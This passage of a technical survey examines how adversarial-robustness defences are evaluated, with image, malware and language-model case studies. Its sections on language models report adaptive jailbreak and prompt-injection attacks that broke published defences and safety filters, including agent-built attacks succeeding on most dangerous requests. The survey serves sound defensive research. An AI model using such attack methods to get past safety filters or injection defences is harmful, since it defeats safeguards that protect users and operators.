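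Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the developers had directed an otherwise sound attack away from the model's own answer instead of the correct label, so when the model had already misclassified an image, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test can't detect this error because the model it builds classifies every original image correctly. In the other, the planted inputs were too easy to find, and random changes alone found them more than 75% of the time.

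The test's difficulty therefore needs tuning. Zimmermann and colleagues start with the hardest version and make it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time, then check that random changes do much worse. They compared three attacks on one defence, which left it with robust accuracies of 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71% respectively. As they made the test harder, the two weaker attacks began to fail, while the strongest still found every planted input.

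All 13 defences turned out to be breakable, so these results show that the test catches most weak evaluations but give less evidence of how often it would reject a sound one. Four of the improved attacks also failed the test, even though they had broken the defences they targeted. Zimmermann and colleagues take this as a sign that still stronger attacks exist. A failed test means that the evaluation gives no reason to trust the defence, but it doesn't show that the defence is useless.

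### AutoAttack and its limits

Most developers don't want to design an attack from scratch, and AutoAttack spares them the tuning. As Croce and colleagues describe it, it runs four attacks in order, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to change:

1. APGD, the version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the usual training loss.
2. APGD with a loss based on the ratio of two differences between class scores.
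3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a particular wrong answer.
4. Square Attack, a black-box attack that needs no gradients.

Each attack can succeed where another fails. The second attack uses a ratio of scores, which stays the same when all scores are multiplied by 30, as in the earlier example, so that kind of masking no longer works. If the gradients are useless for some other reason, Square Attack may still succeed because it doesn't use them.

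AutoAttack is nevertheless a fixed procedure, and a new defence may obstruct all four parts. RobustBench excludes the types of model on which this is most likely and flags results that look unreliable, but its CIFAR-100 leaderboard still includes an entry that AutoAttack overrated. The entry adds MeanSparse to the top-ranked network:

| Model | Under AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|
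| Network without MeanSparse | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| Network with MeanSparse | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse seemed to raise robust accuracy by 2.1 points. Under an attack adapted to MeanSparse, it instead lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 points, and the result on CIFAR-10 was similar. RobustBench apparently hadn't flagged the AutoAttack result as unreliable, so the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that a result is reliable.

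AutoAttack has otherwise held up well on this leaderboard. Only four of the 38 entries have a best known accuracy below the AutoAttack figure, and except for MeanSparse, the difference is at most 0.11 points. Most of the entries use some form of adversarial training, which doesn't usually mask gradients when the training uses a strong attack. The figures may also agree partly because nobody has tried very hard to beat AutoAttack on the lower-ranked models.

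A good attack can also fail because of its implementation. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to compare 102 attacks on nine networks with the same limit on computation. For each network, they plotted accuracy against perturbation budget under every attack and combined the lowest points into one curve. An attack's "optimality" score measures how close its own curve comes to this combined curve. APGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Only a few attacks came consistently close to the combined curve. That curve shows only the best results so far, so a perfect score wouldn't rule out a better attack.

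### The record of re-evaluations

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. It lists four batches of published defences that researchers broke: ten in 2017, eight in 2018 by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, thirteen in 2020 and nine in 2022.

According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no developers tested their defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third did by 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. To check whether this had made the published numbers more reliable, Tramèr's team picked 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences, choosing each for its distinct idea and before knowing whether they could break it. They substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13, in most cases to the level of an undefended baseline.

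The original evaluations often reused an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one. Others added terms and stages to the attack, which made it harder to optimise and debug. Tramèr and colleagues' attacks were consistently simpler and used only techniques already in the literature. They also found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. This can happen when the attack used in training is too weak to find good examples to train on.

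We can't infer from these counts what share of all defences would fail. Re-evaluators tend to choose defences that look suspicious or illustrate a point, and failed attempts to break a defence are rarely published. Tramèr and colleagues' 13 out of 13 is better evidence than most because they reported every defence they selected. Re-evaluation is also slow. The researchers in the 2018 work spent five times as long re-implementing defences as attacking them. Adversarial training is the main exception to the pattern, because better attacks have lowered its measured accuracy without destroying it.

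A more recent case shows the same errors recurring. "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence from 2024, gives the network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, takes a prediction from several layers and combines them with a rule called CrossMax. It seemed promising for two reasons. It did well under AutoAttack, and when its developers altered a blank image to raise the score for "cat", the result had cat-like features, which is common in truly robust models. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested it on 100 images from each dataset at a budget of 8:

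| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Replayed from a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also more computation and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and an adapted APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Running PGD for longer beat AutoAttack, and examples made on a slightly different model worked better than a direct attack on the real one. These results are strong evidence of gradient masking by the logic of the 2019 checklist. The original evaluation also passed the planted-example test on only 60% of images, so its developers could have learned of the problem without inventing a new attack.

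Zhang and colleagues report a success rate on CIFAR-100 of 52% for AutoAttack and more than 85% for their own attack. Both figures count errors over all images, including the 36% that the model misclassified without an attack. The evasion rates, which count only images the model originally classified correctly, are roughly 25% and 79%, a much larger difference.

The re-evaluation also had a serious error. In its first version, the attack ran in stages and measured each stage's change from the output of the previous stage instead of from the original image. Some images therefore changed by up to ten times the budget, and attacks on those images could not show whether the defence was robust within the budget. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the bug. Zhang and colleagues now save the altered images and check them with a separate program that contains none of the attack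 code.

### Defences for language models

Developers of language-model defences have largely repeated the early history of image defences. Many of these defences are meant to stop jailbreaks or prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Developers often test them on a fixed collection of known attacks, much like replaying the baseline's adversarial examples. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) judges this practice to be worse than that of image researchers a decade earlier. Its researchers fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences using attacks that adapt to the defence. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) found that most evaluations of agents still use a fixed attack.

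*AutoDojo* (2026) measures the difference for several defences against prompt injection. The table shows two filters protecting a GPT-4o-mini agent. Without an attack or a filter, this agent completes 46.7% of its tasks.

| Filter | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adapted attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 6.6% | 14.8% | 25.0% |
| ProtectAI | 8.2% | 19.1% | 1.7% |

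Adapting the attacks more than doubled their success against both filters. The rates are still fairly low, but ProtectAI's low rate means little because the agent can hardly do anything with that filter in place. A defence called ROPE did better, keeping most of the agent's usefulness while the adapted attacks had little success against it. ROPE may be robust, or it may only obstruct this way of adapting attacks. Image researchers face the same question after every failed attack.

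### AI agents as evaluators

If adaptive attacks take experts weeks, most defences will never face one. Carlini, Rando and colleagues therefore built AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark that measures how well AI agents can break published image defences without help. They began with 211 papers that had public code but could get the code from only 46 to run. The rest failed mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. The researchers took 51 defences from those 46 papers and added 24 simplified ones from a self-study course.

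For each defence, the agent receives the code and 1,000 images and must return altered images within the budget. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images falls below half its clean accuracy. This criterion is coarse and can miss large overstatements of robustness. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has 45.8% accuracy under attack, and half its clean accuracy is 43.7%, so it would not count as broken even if its developer had claimed 60% accuracy under attack.

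In the published version of the benchmark, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) give these results:

| Agent | Course defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

The two individual agents are almost equal on the course exercises, but Opus 4 breaks more than twice as many real defences. Success on tidy code, like that in the exercises, is therefore a poor guide to how useful an agent would be to an evaluator.

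In the earlier preprint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form and obtained gradients for 22. A single-step attack worked on 13 and a multi-step one on 11. When the gradients existed but did not help the attack, the agent never found the cause. It could carry out a standard attack but could not diagnose gradient masking, and diagnosing it is the main skill that adaptive evaluation requires. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that version didn't have.

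These scores are from 2025 and probably understate what agents can do now. The benchmark's results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The best evidence from 2026 concerns language models. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave coding agents more than 30 existing attack methods, a fixed computing budget and a program that scored each attempt, then let them develop new methods. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a safety model from OpenAI, the best new method succeeded on up to 80% of a set of dangerous requests, while existing methods stayed below 50%. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, it succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method.

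In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". *Claudini* argues that automated search of this kind should now be the minimum standard for testing a defence. The AutoAdvExBench agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in early 2025, so cost is no longer much of a reason to skip such testing. But an agent's failure is as ambiguous as any other failed attack, and most of the defences that survived the 2025 agents did so because the agents couldn't run the code or obtain usable gradients.

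## Results that hold for only one attack or one budget

Even when an attack runs as intended, its result may not hold for other attacks or budgets. A defended model usually appears most robust under the attack and budget that its developer used in training, so testing it only under those conditions is a poor way to estimate its robustness under others.

### Testing with the training attack

Adversarial training can lower a network's loss either by removing inputs that evade it or by masking its gradients from the training attack, and a test with the same attack doesn't distinguish the two. A network trained on FGSM can therefore pass an FGSM test and still fail against PGD. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing only with the training attack, even if it is the strongest one known, because it is probably no longer the strongest against a model trained to resist it.

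*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) compared PGD with an attack that starts from a distant image the model already misclassifies, then follows the decision boundary towards the original. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 images, with budgets on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Network | Budget | PGD | Boundary-following attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained on PGD | 0.33 | 60.1% | 49.1% |
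| CIFAR-10, trained on PGD | 0.03 | 57.1% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 0.0006 | 51.0% | 37.0% |

Testing the MNIST network with PGD alone would overstate its accuracy by at least 11 points, but on CIFAR-10 a second attack barely changes the result. Overfitting to PGD may not explain the whole MNIST gap, since PGD did even worse on the undefended network, which was not trained against PGD. A second attack is most useful if it searches differently from the first. Running both PGD and BIM, an older attack, adds little because they are nearly identical apart from PGD's random start.

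### Combining attacks item by item

After running several attacks, many evaluators report the lowest accuracy that any one of them produced. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, recommends attack bundling instead. An item counts as evaded if any attack evades it, and only then does the evaluator average over items. For a set of attacks $\mathcal{A}$, the combined accuracy is

$$R_{\mathcal{A}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i)) = y_i\big] \;\le\; \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} R_a.$$

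Suppose a model classifies 100 items correctly, and each of three attacks evades it on a different 30:

| Items | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | evades | fails | fails | evades |
| 31–60 | fails | evades | fails | evades |
| 61–90 | fails | fails | evades | evades |
| 91–100 | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| **Evasion rate** | **30%** | **30%** | **30%** | **90%** |

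Robust accuracy is 70% against the strongest single attack, but only 10% against an attacker who tries all three. The difference depends on how much the attacks' successes overlap. If all three succeeded on the same 30 items, the combined evasion rate would be 30%, and if their successes were independent, it would be $1 - 0.7^3$, or 65.7%. In Goodfellow's extreme case, each of $n$ attacks succeeds on a different one of $n$ items. Each attack's evasion rate is $1/n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows, but the combined rate is always 100%.

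Real gaps are often much smaller, and Carlini and colleagues note that the strongest single attack usually comes very close to the combined result. When Goodfellow combined a 40-step PGD, a 1,000-step PGD and random noise on an MNIST network, the combination was only slightly stronger than the 1,000-step attack alone. Attacks on text can overlap less in the inputs they succeed on. Lan and colleagues' four inserted instructions together changed nearly 1.5 times as many of Jev's correct answers as the most effective one did alone.

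Combining results across attacks requires only a record of which items each attack succeeded on. It can save computation, because later attacks can skip the items that earlier ones succeeded on, as in AutoAttack. Each random restart of PGD counts as a separate attack. Combining also settles which of two defences is more robust when each does better under a different attack, provided that both face the same threat model.

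The method assumes that the attacker can try many altered inputs and keep the one that works. A white-box attacker can do this privately on a copy of the model. An attacker without a copy may lose their account after a few suspicious attempts. An attacker who sees the original input only at the last moment may not have time to run several attacks.

Repeated tries can inflate the evasion rate measured against a randomised defence. Suppose a defence gives a random wrong answer 5% of the time, whatever the input. With 50 tries per item, the evaluator would see at least one wrong answer on $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or 92%, of items, although none of the altered inputs would work more than 5% of the time when sent again. Goodfellow suggests choosing the input that does best on average over several runs. Measuring that input's success rate on fresh runs then removes the effect of luck in choosing it.

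### Averaging over attacks

Some comparisons average a model's accuracy over all the attacks tested, so adding weak attacks makes the model look more robust. In a hypothetical example from Goodfellow, a model has error rates of 3%, 11% and 99% under three attacks, an average of 37.7%. Adding seven more attacks as weak as the first would cut the average to 13.4%, but the model would still misclassify 99% of inputs under the third attack.

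A 2019 paper at a leading security conference presented DeepSec, a platform for comparing attacks and defences. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform* (Carlini, 2019) points out that the paper highlighted a defence called NAT as having the highest average security on CIFAR-10. This average was misleading, because NAT had lower accuracy under actual attacks than Mądry and colleagues' defence by every distance measure. DeepSec also tested defences on adversarial examples made against undefended models, and its version of Mądry and colleagues' defence used too small a network and 20 passes through the training data instead of 83.

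DeepSec also averaged across threat models. A score of 60% meant that an attacker would fail 60% of the time if they chose a distance measure at random, with a 50% chance of $\ell_\infty$, 45% of $\ell_2$ and 5% of $\ell_0$ (the number of changed values), and then picked a random attack of that type. An average can suit accidental faults, which aren't aimed at a model's weaknesses, but a real attacker will use whatever works best instead of choosing at random.

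DeepSec's comparison of attacks was also flawed because its success rates had different denominators. Against one defence, DeepSec reported a success rate of 39% for an attack called LLC and only 16.3% for ILLC, a stronger related attack. But the LLC rate covered just the 134 items on which LLC had fooled the baseline, while the ILLC rate covered all 1,000. LLC succeeded on about 52 items and ILLC on 163.

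### Accuracy as the budget grows

A result at one budget is a single point on a curve. Let $r_i$ be the smallest change that makes the model misclassify item $i$, with $r_i = 0$ if the model already gets it wrong. Robust accuracy at budget $\epsilon$ is the share of items that need a larger change:

$$R(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[r_i > \epsilon].$$

Suppose the smallest changes that make a classifier mislabel each of ten images are 0, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10, 12 and 20 on the pixel scale from 0 to 255. Clean accuracy is 90%, and robust accuracy is 70% at a budget of 4, 40% at 8 and 10% at 16.

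Some attacks search for the smallest change to each input that evades the classifier. One run of such an attack gives the evasion rate at every budget once the evaluator sorts the changes by size. PGD works at a fixed budget, so the evaluator must run it at each budget or search for the smallest successful budget for each input. To combine several attacks, the evaluator keeps the smallest successful change that any of them found for each input.

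Two such curves can cross. Suppose model A has the accuracies above on a large test set, and model B starts lower but falls more slowly:

| Budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 70% | 62% |
| 8/255 | 40% | 48% |

A is eight points better at the smaller budget and eight points worse at the larger one, so a developer could truthfully present either model as more robust by publishing only one row. If accuracy falls in a straight line between the two budgets, the curves cross at 6/255, where both models have 55% accuracy. Averaging the two rows also gives 55% for each model, which hides the difference. B is the better choice against an attacker with a budget of 8/255, and A is better against one with a budget between 4/255 and 6/255.

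Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, recommend comparing whole curves for this reason. Rankings of attacks can change with the budget too. Wang and colleagues built adversarial examples on an undefended network and tested them on three others. Of seven attacks, BFA had the second-highest average success rate at a budget of 16/255 (51.4%) but the fourth-highest at 4/255 (6.9%).

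Differences also shrink at extreme budgets, where every model's accuracy is close to either its clean value or zero. Brendel and colleagues therefore chose a budget for each network at which the best attack left roughly 50% accuracy. This is sensible for comparing attacks on one model, but it would give two defended models different budgets.

#### The median and the area under the curve

Evaluators often summarise a curve by the median smallest evading change, which is the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%. For the ten images above, it is 6.5. Evaluators don't have to choose a budget in advance to use the median, but it still describes only one point on the curve. If the changes of 2, 3 and 5 shrank to 0.1, the median would stay at 6.5, while accuracy at a budget of 1 would fall from 90% to 60%.

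Like measured robust accuracy, a measured median distance is an upper bound, because a better attack may find smaller changes. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, Brendel and colleagues found a median $\ell_2$ distance of 3.24 with a widely used attack, 1.59 with a newer one and 1.15 with their own. Comparing the first figure with another model's result under the third attack could overstate the network's relative robustness by a factor of nearly three.

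The area under the curve takes every budget into account. It equals the average smallest evading change, which is 7.4 for the ten images. Because images that the model already gets wrong contribute zero,

$$\int_0^\infty R(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i = C\,\bar r,$$

where $C$ is clean accuracy and $\bar r$ is the average smallest evading change among the images first classified correctly. A model with 95% clean accuracy and $\bar r = 6$ has an area of 5.7. One with 80% clean accuracy and $\bar r = 7$ has an area of 5.6, even though its correct answers take larger changes to overturn. Cinà and colleagues conclude that the area can't fairly compare models with different clean accuracies. It is still a reasonable measure of overall performance, but it doesn't isolate how hard correct answers are to change.

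Large distances also strongly affect the area. The image with a smallest evading change of 20 contributes 2.0 of the 7.4, even though an attacker limited to 8 could not evade the model on it. Stopping the curve at 8 reduces the area to 5.5, but the choice of stopping point can affect which model scores better. Showing the full curve with the relevant budget marked avoids these problems.

### Attacks outside the stated threat model

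A developer who claims robustness to $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 8/255 makes no claim about $\ell_2$ changes or rotations. Carlini and colleagues say that an attack outside the stated threat model doesn't refute the defence, though it may show that the defence has limited practical use. A developer who claims general robustness should test the defence more widely. For images, they suggest testing with rotations and shifts, common corruptions, and increasing amounts of random noise, without training on any of these.

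*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench's $\ell_\infty$ leaderboard under several kinds of change to the images. Accuracy was 12.3 points lower on average across these kinds than under $\ell_\infty$ attacks alone, and 23.5 points lower under the kind that was worst for each model. The abstract describes 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but the detailed results show a gap of 11.2 points. Attacks limited by $\ell_1$, the total size of the changes, consistently lowered accuracy the most.

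The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Distances in different norms have no common scale, and Talluri's $\ell_2$ budgets alone range from 0.1 to 2.0, so other budgets could make the drop much smaller or larger. The $\ell_1$ attack, EAD, may also have been too weak. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, Brendel and colleagues found that EAD's median change was about 2.5 times as large as their own attack's. The worst case here is also the lowest accuracy against any single kind of change. An attacker who could choose the kind for each image would do at least as well, and probably better.

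Talluri also discusses MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. Worst-case accuracy was below random guessing even when average accuracy had improved. The harshest setting determines worst-case accuracy, so this measure is meaningful only if a defender needs to withstand every setting included. Carlini criticised DeepSec for using $\ell_\infty$ budgets as high as 0.6, which let an attacker turn any image into a faint version of any other.

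Results may also fail to carry over when the budget stays the same but the attacker prepares differently. Wang and colleagues tested purification defences, which try to remove an attacker's changes before passing the image to an ordinary classifier. Their eight purifiers ranged from blurring and JPEG compression to diffusion models, which add noise to an image and then generate a cleaned version. They ran two attacks at 4/255 on 500 images:

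- **Ordinary PGD** attacked the classifier and ignored the purifier. The defended systems then got an average of 16.5% of images wrong.
- **PGD through another purifier** attacked the same classifier behind a ninth purifier, called DDIM, and averaged over its randomness. The researchers then reused the altered images on the other eight systems without changing them. The average error was 79.5%, and the lowest for any system was 58.0%.

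The published averages of 25.7% and 80.4% are higher because they include the classifier with no purifier. The attack did not cause all of the errors, since the eight systems also misclassified an average of 7.3% of the unaltered images, but this is far too few to explain the difference. The attacker knew the classifier, which was the same in every system, so the result concerns only the protection that the purifiers add.

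The error rate depended heavily on which purifier was used to make the altered images. When the target used a diffusion purifier called DiffPure, images made through DDIM caused errors 63.6% of the time, but those made through a simple blurring filter did so only 7.4% of the time. Testing with only the blurring filter would have made DiffPure appear resistant to attacks from other purifiers. Switching randomly between purifiers is also a doubtful defence if one altered image can defeat most of them.

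Adversarially trained classifiers shared fewer weaknesses. Among four of them, images altered to fool one caused errors in another only 5.8% of the time on average, while direct attacks succeeded 14.2% to 42.0% of the time. Defences that protect malware detectors against one attack can also fail against another.

### The dispute over distance budgets

Most of these results measure an attack by the distance between the original and the altered input. Researchers disagree about whether this is a useful test of security.

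*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* makes the main case against limiting attacks to small changes. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system in which attackers would have to make changes nobody could notice, and found no compelling example. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or add a border, and viewers will accept the change because they also want the stream to evade detection. A spammer can design an image from scratch, so there is no original to compare it with. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works whatever model the car uses.

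Distance is also a poor measure of what people notice. A one-pixel sideways shift of a picture is barely visible, but along a sharp edge between black and white it changes pixel values by 255, about 32 times a budget of 8. A budget large enough to allow such shifts would also allow obvious changes.

Supporters of distance budgets mostly accept these points but, like Carlini and colleagues, value their precision. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, say that robustness to small changes is necessary but not sufficient for general robustness, and that it allowed researchers to compare methods numerically. They contrast it with jailbreaking, where the attacker may write anything and researchers disagree about which outputs count as harmful. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*,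 add that attacks are harder to check on language models. Automated attacks on these models often fail even without a budget or a defence, so such a failure no longer proves that the attack is faulty.

Whether a model needs to be robust to small changes depends on the attacker. An attacker who may make any change that leaves a picture recognisable can make small pixel changes, so a model that fails against those also fails against this attacker. The argument doesn't work for malware, where even a small change may break the program. Even where robustness to small changes is necessary, it isn't enough to rank models, because a model with higher accuracy at 8/255 may still be worse against cropping or rotation.

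Rando and colleagues acknowledge that even this simplified problem remains largely unsolved after a decade. Schwinn and colleagues blame the slow progress on researchers who pursued better benchmark numbers without rigorous evaluation. Precise budgets did let other researchers prove that many defences had failed, which is much harder when a claim has no clear limits. Rando and colleagues also present the opposing view that the field has become harder to measure because it has turned from toy problems to real ones.

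Rando and colleagues propose that each paper state whether it aims to find real vulnerabilities or to advance scientific understanding, and that readers judge it accordingly. By that standard, a distance budget is a good way to test whether one training method produces more robust networks than another. A company choosing a filter for pirated video would learn more from tests on cropped, reframed and re-recorded streams.

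## Detectors, alarm thresholds and models that may decline to answer

For an image classifier, any wrong answer can count as an evasion. A malware detector or safety filter has only two classes, harmful and harmless, and is evaded only when a harmful input passes as harmless. Harmful inputs are usually rare, which makes accuracy misleading.

Suppose 1,000 files out of a million are malicious. A detector that never raises an alarm gives no protection, yet its accuracy is 99.9%. A detector that catches 900 of the malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones has a lower accuracy, 98.99%.

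### True positives, false positives and the operating point

Evaluators avoid this problem by measuring the two classes separately. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful items that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that it flags:

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{\text{harmful items flagged}}{\text{all harmful items}}, \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{\text{harmless items flagged}}{\text{all harmless items}}.$$

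The second detector above has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, and the silent one has 0% for both. Unlike accuracy, these rates don't depend on the mix of harmful and harmless items in the test set.

Most detectors give each input a score and raise an alarm if the score reaches a threshold $\tau$. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every threshold. A detector in use has one threshold, which corresponds to one point on this curve, called its operating point. Developers usually choose it by deciding what false-positive rate they can tolerate.

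The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI models, recommends it among other measures for judging safety filters. However, the AUC covers all thresholds, including those that nobody would use. A detector that caught nothing at false-positive rates below 1% and everything at higher rates would have an AUC of 0.99, but be worthless to anyone who could tolerate a rate of only 0.5%.

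### How more alarms lower the evasion rate

For a detector, the evasion rate $E$ is measured only on harmful items, so the TPR under attack is $\text{TPR}\,(1-E)$, just as robust accuracy is $C(1-E)$. Both TPR and $E$ depend on the threshold, so a developer can lower the evasion rate by changing the threshold, without improving the detector.

For example, suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 0 for harmless files and 3 for malicious files. An attack lowers the score of every malicious file by 1. Only the threshold changes between the rows below.

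| FPR | TPR without attack | TPR under attack | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 46.4% | 13.8% | 70.3% |
| 1% | 75.0% | 37.2% | 50.4% |
| 5% | 91.2% | 63.9% | 30.0% |
| 10% | 95.7% | 76.4% | 20.2% |

If a developer tested a "defended" model at an FPR of 5% and the baseline at 1%, the evasion rate would drop by 20 points even if the two models were identical. Giving both models the same threshold, such as 0.5, doesn't solve this, because training changes the scores and the same threshold can produce different FPRs. The evaluator should instead match the FPRs:

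1. Run every model on the same held-out harmless items.
2. Set each model's threshold so that it flags the chosen share of them, say 1%.
3. Measure each model's TPR and evasion rate at its own threshold.
4. Repeat at other FPRs, because two ROC curves can cross.

Low FPRs need many harmless items. With 2,000 of them, an FPR of 0.5% depends on just the ten highest scores.

### What a 1% false-positive rate means in practice

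In the million files above, the detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% raises 900 true alerts. It also raises 9,990 false ones, because 1% of 999,000 harmless files is a large number. Only 8.3% of its alerts are correct. This share is the detector's precision, and if $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are harmful (the base rate),

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

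On a test set with equal numbers of malicious and harmless files, the same detector would have a precision of 98.9%. Precision on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms an analyst will have to investigate.

An attack lowers precision further. If half of the 900 detected files evade the detector, 450 true alerts remain among the same 9,990 false ones, and precision falls to 4.3%. Suppose a defence then cuts the evasion rate from 50% to 25% but raises the FPR from 1% to 2%, with the TPR on unaltered files still at 90%. The detector then catches 225 more malicious files but raises 9,990 more false alerts, or about 44 for each extra catch. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed file does and how much it costs to check an alert.

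### Nine versions of one malware detector

Li and colleagues compared models at matched false-positive rates in their study of AdvDA, a Windows malware detector that adapts as malware changes. This adaptation matters because 27% to 50% of the malware families in each month of their 2024 data had not appeared the month before.

AdvDA turns each file into an image and classifies it with a neural network. Every month it retrains on older files, with malware from March to May, plus 500 labelled files from the current month. During training, a second network is trained to distinguish old files from new ones by their internal features. The detector learns features that make this difficult, so that its training on old files also applies to new ones. Li and colleagues trained it on July's files and tested it on August's, then repeated this month by month through December, for a total of five test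 windows.

The evaluation used two attacks. White-box PGD changed the image's pixel values over 20 steps, with budgets of 2/255 and 8/255. The altered image may not correspond to any working program, so PGD tests the network more than it imitates a real attacker. MalGuise is a black-box attack that changes the program file itself while preserving its function, using only the detector's score.

The nine models were the undefended AdvDA and eight versions fine-tuned on attacked files. Six were trained on PGD examples, using a method called DART, and two on files altered by MalGuise. All eight used attacked versions of the new month's files but differed in how they treated the old ones. In the results table below, "clean" means the old files stayed unaltered, and "adv" means the researchers attacked them too. "kl" means the researchers altered the old files to change the model's output as much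 as possible, whether or not the answer became wrong.

Li and colleagues set each model's threshold on the same harmless files at FPRs of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. They then attacked only the common set, the malware that all nine models detected at that FPR:

| FPR | August | September | October | November | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 97 | 54 | 85 | 257 | 130 |
| 1% | 270 | 188 | 332 | 331 | 224 |
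| 2% | 453 | 317 | 482 | 541 | 359 |

The dataset has 1,337 malware files from September, but at the strictest setting only 54 were left to attack.

The results below are averages over the five windows and, except for training time, the three FPRs. The TPR covers all the unaltered test malware, not just the common set.

| Model | Evasion rate, PGD at 8/255 | Evasion rate, MalGuise | Clean TPR | Training hours per window |
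|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDA, undefended | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| DART (clean), 2/255 | 99.9% | 15.0% | 68.4% | 0.71 |
| DART (adv), 2/255 | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| DART (kl), 2/255 | 86.7% | 11.6% | 69.0% | 1.08 |
| DART (clean), 8/255 | 79.5% | 14.1% | 58.8% | 0.71 |
| DART (adv), 8/255 | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| DART (kl), 8/255 | 15.6% | 14.8% | 60.1% | 1.08 |
| MalGuise (clean) | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
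| MalGuise (adv) | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Protection against one attack did not carry over to the other. PGD evaded both MalGuise-trained models every time, as it did the undefended one. MalGuise evaded the DART models 10.2% to 15.0% of the time, compared with 12.9% for the undefended model. These rates varied by 7 to 14 percentage points from month to month, so the differences between them mean little.

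DART's protection also depended on the perturbation budget. Under PGD at 2/255, the three models trained at that budget had evasion rates of 28.6% (clean), 3.2% (adv) and 3.7% (kl), compared with 100% for the undefended model. At 8/255, their evasion rates rose to between 76% and 99.9%. Training at 8/255 gave much better protection against the 8/255 attack but lowered clean TPR by 10 to 16 points.

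MalGuise (adv) has the lowest evasion rate under the MalGuise attack, but its clean TPR is 32 to 44 percentage points below the undefended model's, depending on the operating point. If the common-set evasion rates held for all detected malware, MalGuise (adv) would catch about 30% of malware under attack, compared with 66% for MalGuise (clean) and 61% for the undefended model.

Those estimates are probably too favorable to the last two models, since the common set contains the malware that is easiest to detect. But MalGuise (clean) would have to lose 57% of its detections, rather than 5.1%, to do as badly as MalGuise (adv). MalGuise (clean) also trains in 46 minutes, while MalGuise (adv) needs more than 18 hours, nearly all of them spent attacking the old files. Li and colleagues recommend MalGuise (clean) against this attack, and the figures support that recommendation.

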